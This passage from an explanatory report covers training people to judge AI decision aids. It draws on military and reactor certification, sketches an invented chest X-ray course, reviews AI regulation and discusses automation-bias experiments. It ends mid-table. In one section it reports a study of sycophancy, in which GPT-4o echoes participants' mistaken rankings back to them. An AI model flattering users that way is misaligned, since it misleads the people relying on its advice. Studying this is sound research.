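US Army gunnery crews also train in stages, working through six numbered tables under Training Circular 3-20.31. The tables run from a hands-on skills test, simulators and drills to basic, practice and qualification shoots. According to Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, trained evaluators at the final stage watch the crew go through ten engagements, record video and audio, and score the crew on how quickly it deals with its targets. A crew needs 70 points out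 of 100 to qualify on an engagement.

In 2020, Brewer and colleagues used this scoring at Fort Carson, Colorado, for four crews who controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside another vehicle. The crews reached the qualifying score in 23 of the 28 reported engagements, seven per crew, and the least experienced crew accounted for four of the five failures. Yet even after substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology. The robotic vehicles' operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 7.

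The crews may have been right to be cautious, because the vehicles had technical problems and could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. But nobody could have told from the scores alone how little the crews used the automation. An operator could likewise ignore her decision aid and still pass a test that scores only results.

Several features of these programmes would work for AI aids:

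- Trainees show that they know the system before they operate it under pressure.
- Examiners plant faults. A failed gauge that contradicts the other instruments is a lot like wrong advice that contradicts an X-ray.
- An outside body approves or conducts the final test.
- People who fail retake only the part they failed.
- Passing once doesn't qualify someone for life.

Other features transfer less well. A reactor crew has written procedures for most of the faults it will face, and a gunnery crew sees at once whether it hit the target, but a radiologist may see no sign in an aid's wrong output that anything has failed. Reactor operators also can't run a plant without instruments, so their examination is a poor model for a test with the aid off.

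Software can also change suddenly. Kahn and colleagues describe an update that Tesla sent to two million cars in December 2023, after an investigation into crashes involving its driver-assistance features. The update included a written summary that drivers could skip, but no training or certification. If an update changes which cases a decision aid gets wrong, operators may watch for errors it no longer makes and miss the new ones. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations and governments may need to require users to requalify. A hospital could require this after major updates as well as at regular intervals.

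Training time is another obstacle. Preparing for a reactor licence usually takes more than a year, which a plant can justify for a few dozen operators. A hospital that wants 300 nurses to use an alert system will have to train each of them in a day or two.

### A programme for a chest X-ray aid

The programme below is an invented example for radiographers who will use an aid that labels each chest X-ray "refer" or "clear". In daily use, the aid is wrong on 5% of images. The numbers illustrate how the stages fit together and do not come from a trial.

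| Step | Hours | Cases | Wrong outputs | Needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test, aid off | 2 | 60 | None | 48 correct |
| Study of the aid | 4 | 20 examples of its errors | 20 | 16 of 20 quiz questions correct |
| Practice 1: own answer first, feedback after each case | 2 | 50 | 20 | Complete all cases |
| Practice 2: own answer first, feedback after every ten cases | 2 | 50 | 15 | Complete all cases |
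| Practice 3: advice shown with the image, feedback at the end | 2 | 50 | 10 | Follow 36 of 40 right outputs and reject 6 of 10 wrong ones |
| Final test, aid on, no feedback | 3 | 100 | 30 | Follow 63 of 70 right outputs and reject 21 of 30 wrong ones |
| Final test, aid off | 2 | 60 | None | 48 correct |

The course takes 17 hours. The trainer withdraws two kinds of help during practice. Feedback comes later and later, and in the third session the radiographer no longer has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, because she won't have to at work.

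The share of wrong outputs falls from 40% to 20% over the three sessions. It stays above the 5% seen in daily use because, at 5%, a session of 50 cases would contain only two or three errors, too few to learn much from. The trainer has to tell trainees that errors are much rarer at work, or they may leave the course too suspicious of the aid.

The final test has separate pass marks for right and wrong outputs. A radiographer who follows all the advice will accept all 70 right outputs but catch none of the 30 errors, and one who rejects half of it at random will fail both marks. The test is also long enough to separate strong candidates from weak ones. Someone who would catch 80% of such errors in the long run has about a 94% chance of catching the 21 needed to pass, while someone who would catch half has about a 2% chance. A borderline radiographer, whose long-run rate is exactly 70%, will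 fall short about four times in ten.

What happens after a fail depends on which part she failed:

- **Either test with the aid off:** she goes back to supervised reading of X-rays, because more practice with the aid won't fix the problem.
- **Too many wrong outputs followed:** she does another 50 practice cases, chosen to include the kinds of error she missed.
- **Too many right outputs rejected:** she practises on cases where the aid was right and she was wrong.

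She retakes the failed part two weeks later with new images. Until she passes, a colleague checks every X-ray she reads with the aid. If she fails again, she and her supervisor decide whether she needs longer training or a different role. The department should also look at how many people fail. If half the group misses the same kind of error, the cause is more likely to be the course or the aid than the radiographers.

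### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare two air-defence systems that do almost the same job, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can classify them as friendly or hostile. Both can leave the decision to fire to a person or fire automatically unless someone stops them. The two services trained their operators differently.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode and noted that crews have very little time to make decisions about a ballistic missile. Critics found that the Army's air-defence training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust the system.

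In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down the two allied aircraft described earlier. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to confirm the engagement, and that person confirmed it on a misidentified track. Requiring human approval didn't help much when the crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. But training was only one cause. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, also found fault with Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures.

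The Navy favoured human judgement over automation. Several qualified sailors, officers and enlisted, take part in identifying an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning, and described training as never-ending. Kahn and colleagues list certification among the ways organisations can differ in their use of the same technology, but they don't describe what crews in either service had to pass to be certified.

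The Navy's approach is not clearly safer, since the worst disaster in the comparison involved Aegis. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

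This looks like a severe case of under-reliance, and Kahn and colleagues present it as an example of harm from a bias against automation. But they also write that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", which suggests that the sailors may have misread the display rather than decided to overrule it. If so, they needed practice at reading the display under fire, whereas distrust would have called for training in when the system is right.

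The comparison can't establish which style of training is better. It rests on a few incidents, and the two services differ in many other ways, including how many people stand watch. The Navy manual also appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. The case does show that training people only to catch the machine's errors is not enough. The Vincennes crew needed to notice that the machine was right and their own expectation was wrong, so practice should include correct advice that contradicts what the trainee expects.

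### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration on military AI all call for some form of training, but none requires operators to pass a test.

Article 4 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems in general, originally required suppliers and organisations that use these systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this requirement on 27 July 2026. Suppliers and user organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. EU legislators explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. Mondaq's legal commentary *The Digital Omnibus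 On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) takes the new wording to mean that organisations should document their training but need not certify individual competence.

The Act has stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Organisations that use one must assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*, paragraph 2). An employer will find it hard to show someone's competence without a test, but the article doesn't specify a method. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, *Article 14* requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work.

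Article 14 also requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on the supplier, although the bias arises in the hospital or office that uses the system, where workload and training affect it. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided. They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias.

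The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include certain systems in employment, education and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would normally include a chest X-ray aid because it is a medical device. If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the high-risk rules will generally apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

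The European Union also gave the Commission power to limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. That power doesn't extend to Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to reduce a hospital's duty to assign competent, trained people.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires training that helps operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, and the armed services must review that training periodically. Its detailed testing requirements apply to the weapon, not the operator. The directive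 doesn't cover software that only sorts intelligence reports for an analyst, because such software isn't a weapon.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has a wider scope that includes decision aids. States that endorse it agree that people who use military AI, or approve its use, should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and each state decides how much training is enough.

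## Does instruction alone change how people use AI advice?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If they were right, the study stage of a course can't make operators safe by itself, however well operators score on the final quiz.

Parasuraman and Manzey based their conclusion on the earlier studies reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, not on a new trial. Those studies found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the bias, like complacency, depends partly on attention. This would explain why a lecture might fail. A military analyst who has learned about automation bias still has three other screens to watch and no more time to check the AI's advice.

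"Prevent" is a high standard, though. A course that halved over-reliance would not meet it, but most hospitals would still want the course. The review is also older than chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many of the newer experiments on instruction use.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The most direct recent test of trained professionals is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) can and can't do, how to word requests to them, and how to evaluate their answers critically.

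Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources, or ignore them. Half the physicians had access to ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments then scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

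| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group still got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, but made roughly four times as many wrong diagnoses in those cases as the other group.

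The researchers concluded that automation bias persists even in physicians with AI training. But the training may still have helped, because everyone in the trial had taken the course and nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. The course worked well if they would have lost 30 points to the same errors, but did nothing if they would also have lost 14. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the test, and give both groups the same planted errors.

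The 14 points may also overstate how much the errors misled people. Suppose a physician spots every planted error and ignores the advice in those cases. She still lacks the correct advice that the other group got, so she will probably score lower even though she relied on the aid perfectly.

An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much that help raises scores. The researchers gave 60 physicians AI training, then randomly assigned them to work with or without a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that help in half of the cases would lower the average score by about 14 points, which is the whole difference found in the later trial.

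The match is partly luck. Physicians with unaltered advice scored much higher in the later trial than in the earlier one, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But the calculation shows that a lower score with bad advice doesn't prove over-reliance. A count of how often physicians gave the planted wrong diagnosis would be better evidence, as would scores from a third group working without ChatGPT.

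The earlier trial has since appeared in *Nature Health*, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where its lead researcher, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, works. In this trial too, all the physicians were trained, and only access to the model varied. The trial shows that access helped these physicians a great deal, but it can't show whether they needed the course to benefit from it. LUMS and the researchers nonetheless both present it as evidence that physicians need AI training.

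*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in the United States in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians. The Pakistani course might explain why the two trials had different results. But they also took place in different countries with different physicians, so the comparison is weak evidence that the course made the difference.

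The earlier Pakistani trial also found signs of under-reliance. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they could have scored higher by following it more often. Yet the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seemed to have missed. A physician who knew this would have a reason to overrule the model in some cases and follow it in others.

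### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. (Kahn also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis.) All cadets learn about military technology and how to work with AI, so the researchers thought cadets might rely on AI more appropriately. The researchers surveyed the cadets in May 2025. For the public sample, they used a 2022 survey in nine countries and selected people aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

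Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. In the next ten trials, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft, which might be partly hidden, and gave a first answer. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

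| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, easier trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, and were less than half as likely to switch to a wrong answer from the AI. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, while the public responded about equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

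Kahn and colleagues report two different sets of overall switching rates. In their text, the cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and the public changed 11.6%, but in their summary tables the rates are 14% and 23%. The tables appear to cover every trial with advice, since the number of trials is about what the design would produce. Including the trials without advice would lower the cadets' rate only to about 12%, so it can't explain the lower rates in the text. Those rates may cover only some of the trials, such as the easier ones, but the researchers don't specify this. The difference between the groups is similar in both sets, with the cadets switching about 39% less often than the public in the tables and 44% less often in the text.

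The rates for wrong advice also depend on which trials are counted. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of a set of trials that includes both right and wrong advice. Among only the easier trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between participants.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that they showed a good deal of algorithm aversion. The figure is doubtful because the researchers say they included only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is close to the total for all the easier trials with AI advice. They also counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly identified a hostile aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer may therefore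 have been counted as rejecting correct advice, in which case much of the apparent aversion is agreement with the AI.

The cadets' attention to testing is a good sign, but it doesn't show that they could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so in this experiment a well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right than an untested one. In real work, it makes sense to give more weight to a well-tested aid, but that doesn't help an operator judge which of its recommendations are wrong.

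### Did training make the difference?

The cadets' training may have helped them, but they were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, which is barely better than guessing between two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep her first answer when an adviser disagrees, but a cadet who can recognize the shape of a wing has good evidence that the adviser is wrong.

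The gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in practice, age, sex, AI background (a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience) and beliefs about AI. However, five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them, since people who knew more should then have followed wrong advice less often. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the measure of AI background was crude. It included only two quiz questions on how AI works, and people also scored points for having used translation websites and film recommendations.

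The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets had three more years to become familiar with AI tools. They attended a selective American academy, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a small course bonus. Military training may also make people more willing to stick to a decision, whatever they have learned about AI.

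Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the evidence. In the article, Horowitz says more cautiously that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. A fairer test would compare cadets who have taken the AI courses with similar cadets who are about to take them.

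### Courses in AI literacy

Several recent experiments do have a comparison group, although most of the participants were members of the public or schoolchildren, not operators.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach people to deal with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by importance in imaginary survival situations, first alone and then again after discussing the items with GPT-4o. They did this for two situations before training and two afterwards.

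All 60 participants watched a short video that introduced AI literacy and mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing clear requests. The other 32 learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of a request and asking for criticism and evidence.

The specialised training didn't make participants' final rankings more accurate, and the model repeated their mistaken choices about as often as before. The model became less likely to put a mistaken item in exactly the same position as the participant had, with the odds falling by about 74% compared with the other group. But the group with specialised training had started with more of this copying, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. The training seems to have changed how participants worded their requests enough to affect the model's answers, but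 not enough to improve their decisions.

In the experiment, people whose first rankings were worse also got worse advice from the model. Asking trainees to record their own answer before seeing the aid's advice is sensible with an X-ray aid, because its advice doesn't depend on what they wrote. With a chatbot, trainees should record their answer but not share it, because the chatbot may repeat their mistake as if it were independent advice.

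*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a sentence, imitate example answers, and choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. These exercises show them how a model can pick up stereotypes and learn to write persuasively. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

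The 274 participants then talked to an AI that tried to persuade them to give to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial, which means a smaller reduction in the share of people persuaded. If half the comparison group had given in, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have done so. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

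Resisting persuasion is different from relying on advice appropriately. People who took the tutorial were somewhat less likely both to give to Save the Children and to pay the AI that had no good reason to ask. Among those who did pay, the tutorial group gave more to charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the AI with no stated reason ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't becoming suspicious of everything. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and none of the three tasks had a right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how well people told good advice from bad. It can't rule out that the tutorial taught general suspicion, like the airport screener's course in the earlier example.

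Self-reported trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, so here too a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference in behaviour.

Even a short course may change what people do with a chatbot. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The researchers recommend teaching students practical skills for managing their use of AI as well as how it works, because students who know how to question an explanation may not think to do so when a chatbot answers fluently. They also recommend measuring students' behaviour, not only asking them about it.

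### General warnings and specific ones

A warning is the easiest form of instruction to give. An employer can put one on a screen or in a briefing, and many AI products already include a notice that the system can make mistakes.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two warnings on people using an AI system to help choose job applicants. One group learned that the system could make errors, another learned that they were responsible for the decision, and a third received only general information. The people warned about errors checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, but those told about their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers.

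People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and careful people may do both without any warning. The group that heard about errors rated its own decisions more highly, but this isn't evidence that the decisions were better. The result on responsibility casts doubt on employers' expectation that staff will be more careful if reminded that the final decision is theirs. Accountability to a colleague who reviews the decision and asks for reasons might work better than a reminder in the instructions.

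In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether people notice false information from AI systems. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. They also distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a warning can affect one without affecting the others. Someone may doubt an answer but have no time to check it, or check it and fail to find the error.

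Kıyak and colleagues showed some medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. These students took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who saw no warning. In another experiment, Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before.

Telling people where a system fails had better results. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. The descriptions helped them find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three different tasks. Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of information promising, but note that there is still little evidence.

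Specific information would help more because people can use it to choose which cases to check. Suppose a radiographer reads 100 chest X-rays with an aid that is wrong on 10 of them. Twenty of the patients were lying down, and 8 of the 10 errors are on their X-rays. She has time to examine 20 images closely. If she knows only that the aid makes mistakes, she might choose 20 images at random, which would cover 2 of the errors on average. If she knows that the aid is wrong more often when patients are lying down, she can examine those 20 images and cover 8. She does the same amount of checking in both cases and needn't trust the aid any less on the other 80.

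This works only if the aid's errors have a pattern that operators can recognise. It could also make them careless about the remaining images, where there are still 2 errors to find.

Instruction that makes people better at using a tool can also backfire. In a 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group staff, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants a short overview of how to write prompts for a language model. On a task beyond the model's ability, consultants given the overview appeared to do worse than those given only the model, possibly because the overview made them more confident in the model without showing them which tasks not to use it for. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023 and may now be able to do that task, but a course that spends most of its time on what the tool can do still risks the same effect.

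Lessons on an aid's particular errors therefore have better support than general lessons on AI or reminders to be careful, although that support comes from a few experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion still holds as literally stated, since none of the newer studies shows that instruction can prevent automation bias. Some of them do show that it can change how people check an aid's output or respond to its advice. The research still lacks a trial that teaches one group of operators about their own aid's errors, gives another group a general course of the same length, and then has both work with planted errors and correct advice.

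Until someone runs one, a department with four hours for the study stage could reasonably spend most of them on cases its own aid got wrong, sorted by type, along with similar cases it got right. If it were training physicians to use the language model from the Pakistani trials, it could start with the 31% of cases in which the physicians did better. A general introduction to AI could take the first half hour. Trainees who have studied these errors might still miss them in practice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was a later trial with 72 physicians who already had AI training. Instead of more teaching, it tested a prompt to scrutinise the advice.

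## Does practice with the aid's errors help?

The most useful evidence on guided practice with an aid's errors comes from experiments that Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin published between 2006 and 2012. They warned all participants that an aid could fail, but let only some see it fail early on. Those participants then checked the aid more and caught more of its later failures, but only failures of the kind they had seen.

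### How meeting a failure could help

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe two feedback loops. When an aid gives good advice, people trust it more and check it less carefully. If nothing goes wrong as a result, they check even less the next time. When the aid fails, their trust falls and they go back to checking. The researchers expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success.

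Suppose a nurse practises with an alert system and learns that one of its alerts was false. She now expects more false alerts, so she checks the patient's chart before acting on the next alert and sees that the patient is fine.

Practice with the aid's errors can fail at any step. If nobody tells a clinician that an alert was false, she has no reason to change her mind about the system. She may learn to doubt its alerts but still assume that a patient without an alert is well. On a busy ward, she may have no time to open the chart. She may open it and miss what it shows, or see what it shows and still trust the system over her own judgment. And if she starts to doubt every alert, she will reject some that are right.

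### The Berlin experiments

The Berlin researchers used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which controls oxygen, pressure and other conditions in the cabin. When something breaks, an aid sounds an alarm, gives a diagnosis and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appears only when she clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. This let the researchers record which readings each person opened. Participants also had two side tasks competing for their attention, one of which was writing down a value every minute.

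Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice and only told others that the aid might fail. The trainees who had met false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. In a fuller study of this kind of training by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), about a fifth of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that people who made this error had generally been accepting the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly.

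Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested practice with missed alarms instead. They recruited 24 engineering students but excluded one for not following the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults without the aid, then practised with it on ten faults in a second session. For half the students, the aid detected all ten faults. For the others, it missed two, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute block how well they had detected the faults, so they couldn't overlook the aid's failures.

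Both groups had heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They then worked with it for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Only warned | Warned, and saw two misses in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
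| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Readings opened, of those needed to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

The groups were tiny (the figures for the first miss correspond to 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap had almost disappeared by the second miss, presumably because the people who had only been warned had now experienced a miss themselves. So practice taught trainees, before a failure that mattered, what the others soon learned on the job. This would matter more in a hospital than in the simulation, because the first patient the aid misses may die and the staff may never find out about the miss.

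Practice with missed alarms did not make people less likely to accept the aid's wrong diagnosis. The aid had already missed two faults in the same session when it misdiagnosed the next one, yet most people in both groups still accepted the diagnosis.

The 2006 study found the reverse. Trainees who had encountered false diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, but they didn't look at the system any more often while the aid was silent. People seem to lose trust only in the function they saw fail, not in the whole aid. This is less certain than the effect on missed alarms, because the 2006 finding came from an exploratory analysis, and an experiment with 23 people could easily fail to detect a modest effect on the other function. Earlier research by Muir and Moray suggested that distrust does spread between functions.

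If the Berlin pattern holds, trainers can have people practise with the aid's errors without making them distrust the whole aid, but the practice has to include every kind of error that matters. Practice on false marks alone wouldn't prepare a radiologist for tumours the aid fails to mark.

### First and second failures

Reichenbach and colleagues tested the feedback loops on 88 engineering students, and Manzey and colleagues later reported the same experiment in more detail. To take part, the students had to pass a test of finding faults without the aid. The researchers told them all that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. Half the students then received a wrong diagnosis at the very start, and all of them received one at the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

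| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Seeing the aid fail once cut the share of participants who later followed its wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. The difference is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and one more error in the group that had seen a failure would have made it non-significant. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no clear difference.

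In this simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so anyone who acted on the false diagnosis soon learned it was wrong. With most decision aids, the trainer has to provide that feedback.

Among the students who worked for the full two hours, trust fell sharply after the early failure and then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but their checking didn't decline as it recovered. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure, and didn't take significantly longer to do so. These results don't quite fit the idea that lower trust makes people check. After one failure, the students may have formed a habit of checking, or become convinced that the instruction to cross-check was serious.

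Checking also didn't guarantee that people caught the error. Of the 11 who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 hadn't opened all the readings they needed, but 5 had. When the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five couldn't report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

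Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", though some of the four may instead have read the display correctly and then misremembered it to fit the answer they had just given. In another experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading. The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, since 93% of a group working without an aid got it right. People who caught the error had slowed down and spent longer on each reading.

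If trainers reward nurses for opening the chart, the nurses may open it but overlook the evidence. It would be better to ask them what the chart shows before they accept the alert.

Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that said training can't prevent automation bias. His experiments don't contradict this, because two people who had been warned and had seen a failure still followed the wrong diagnosis. But a fall from 20% to 5% is a large effect for one planted error. It's unclear whether hospitals would see anything similar, because the participants were students who used the aid for a few hours, and the share who followed a wrong diagnosis varied from about 20% to 75% across the Berlin experiments.

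### Lessons built around the AI's weak spots

One planted error can prompt people to check, but they don't learn from it where to look. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*) tried to teach people where to look by finding the kinds of cases in which people used an AI badly and building a lesson around each. The AI models in their experiments are now long out of date, but the method can work with newer ones.

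It has four steps:

1. Have people do the task alone, and then with the AI but without training. This shows where people are right by themselves and when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. Convert every case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that cases with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Search for groups of similar cases, called regions, in which a single rule ("use the AI" or "ignore the AI") would improve most on what people already do.
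4. Have a language model describe each region in words.

The search in step 3 looks for the region with the largest gain:

gain = errors people make with their present habits − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose 200 images show empty motorways at night. People currently get 150 of them right, and the AI gets 180 right. The rule "use the AI" would reduce their errors from 50 to 20, a gain of 30. The program keeps a region only if the gain is big enough, the region is neither too small nor too large, and the same rule suits most of the cases in it. It then looks for the next region, counting only the gain a new rule would add to that of the rules already found.

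A language model's first description of a region is often too vague. In one of the researchers' examples, it described a set of images as motorways at night but left out that the roads were empty. The program therefore looks for counterexamples, which are cases outside the region that fit the description and cases inside it that don't, and gives them to the model so it can revise the description. After comparing the images with busy city streets at night, the model added that the motorways were clear of traffic.

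Each region becomes a lesson. The trainee judges a case with the AI's answer available, then learns whether she was right and whether the AI was. Next she reads the rule and the description, sees how accurate people and the AI are on such cases, and can look through more examples. She does the lessons she got wrong a second time.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on about 50 people per condition, recruited online. Participants judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

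| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
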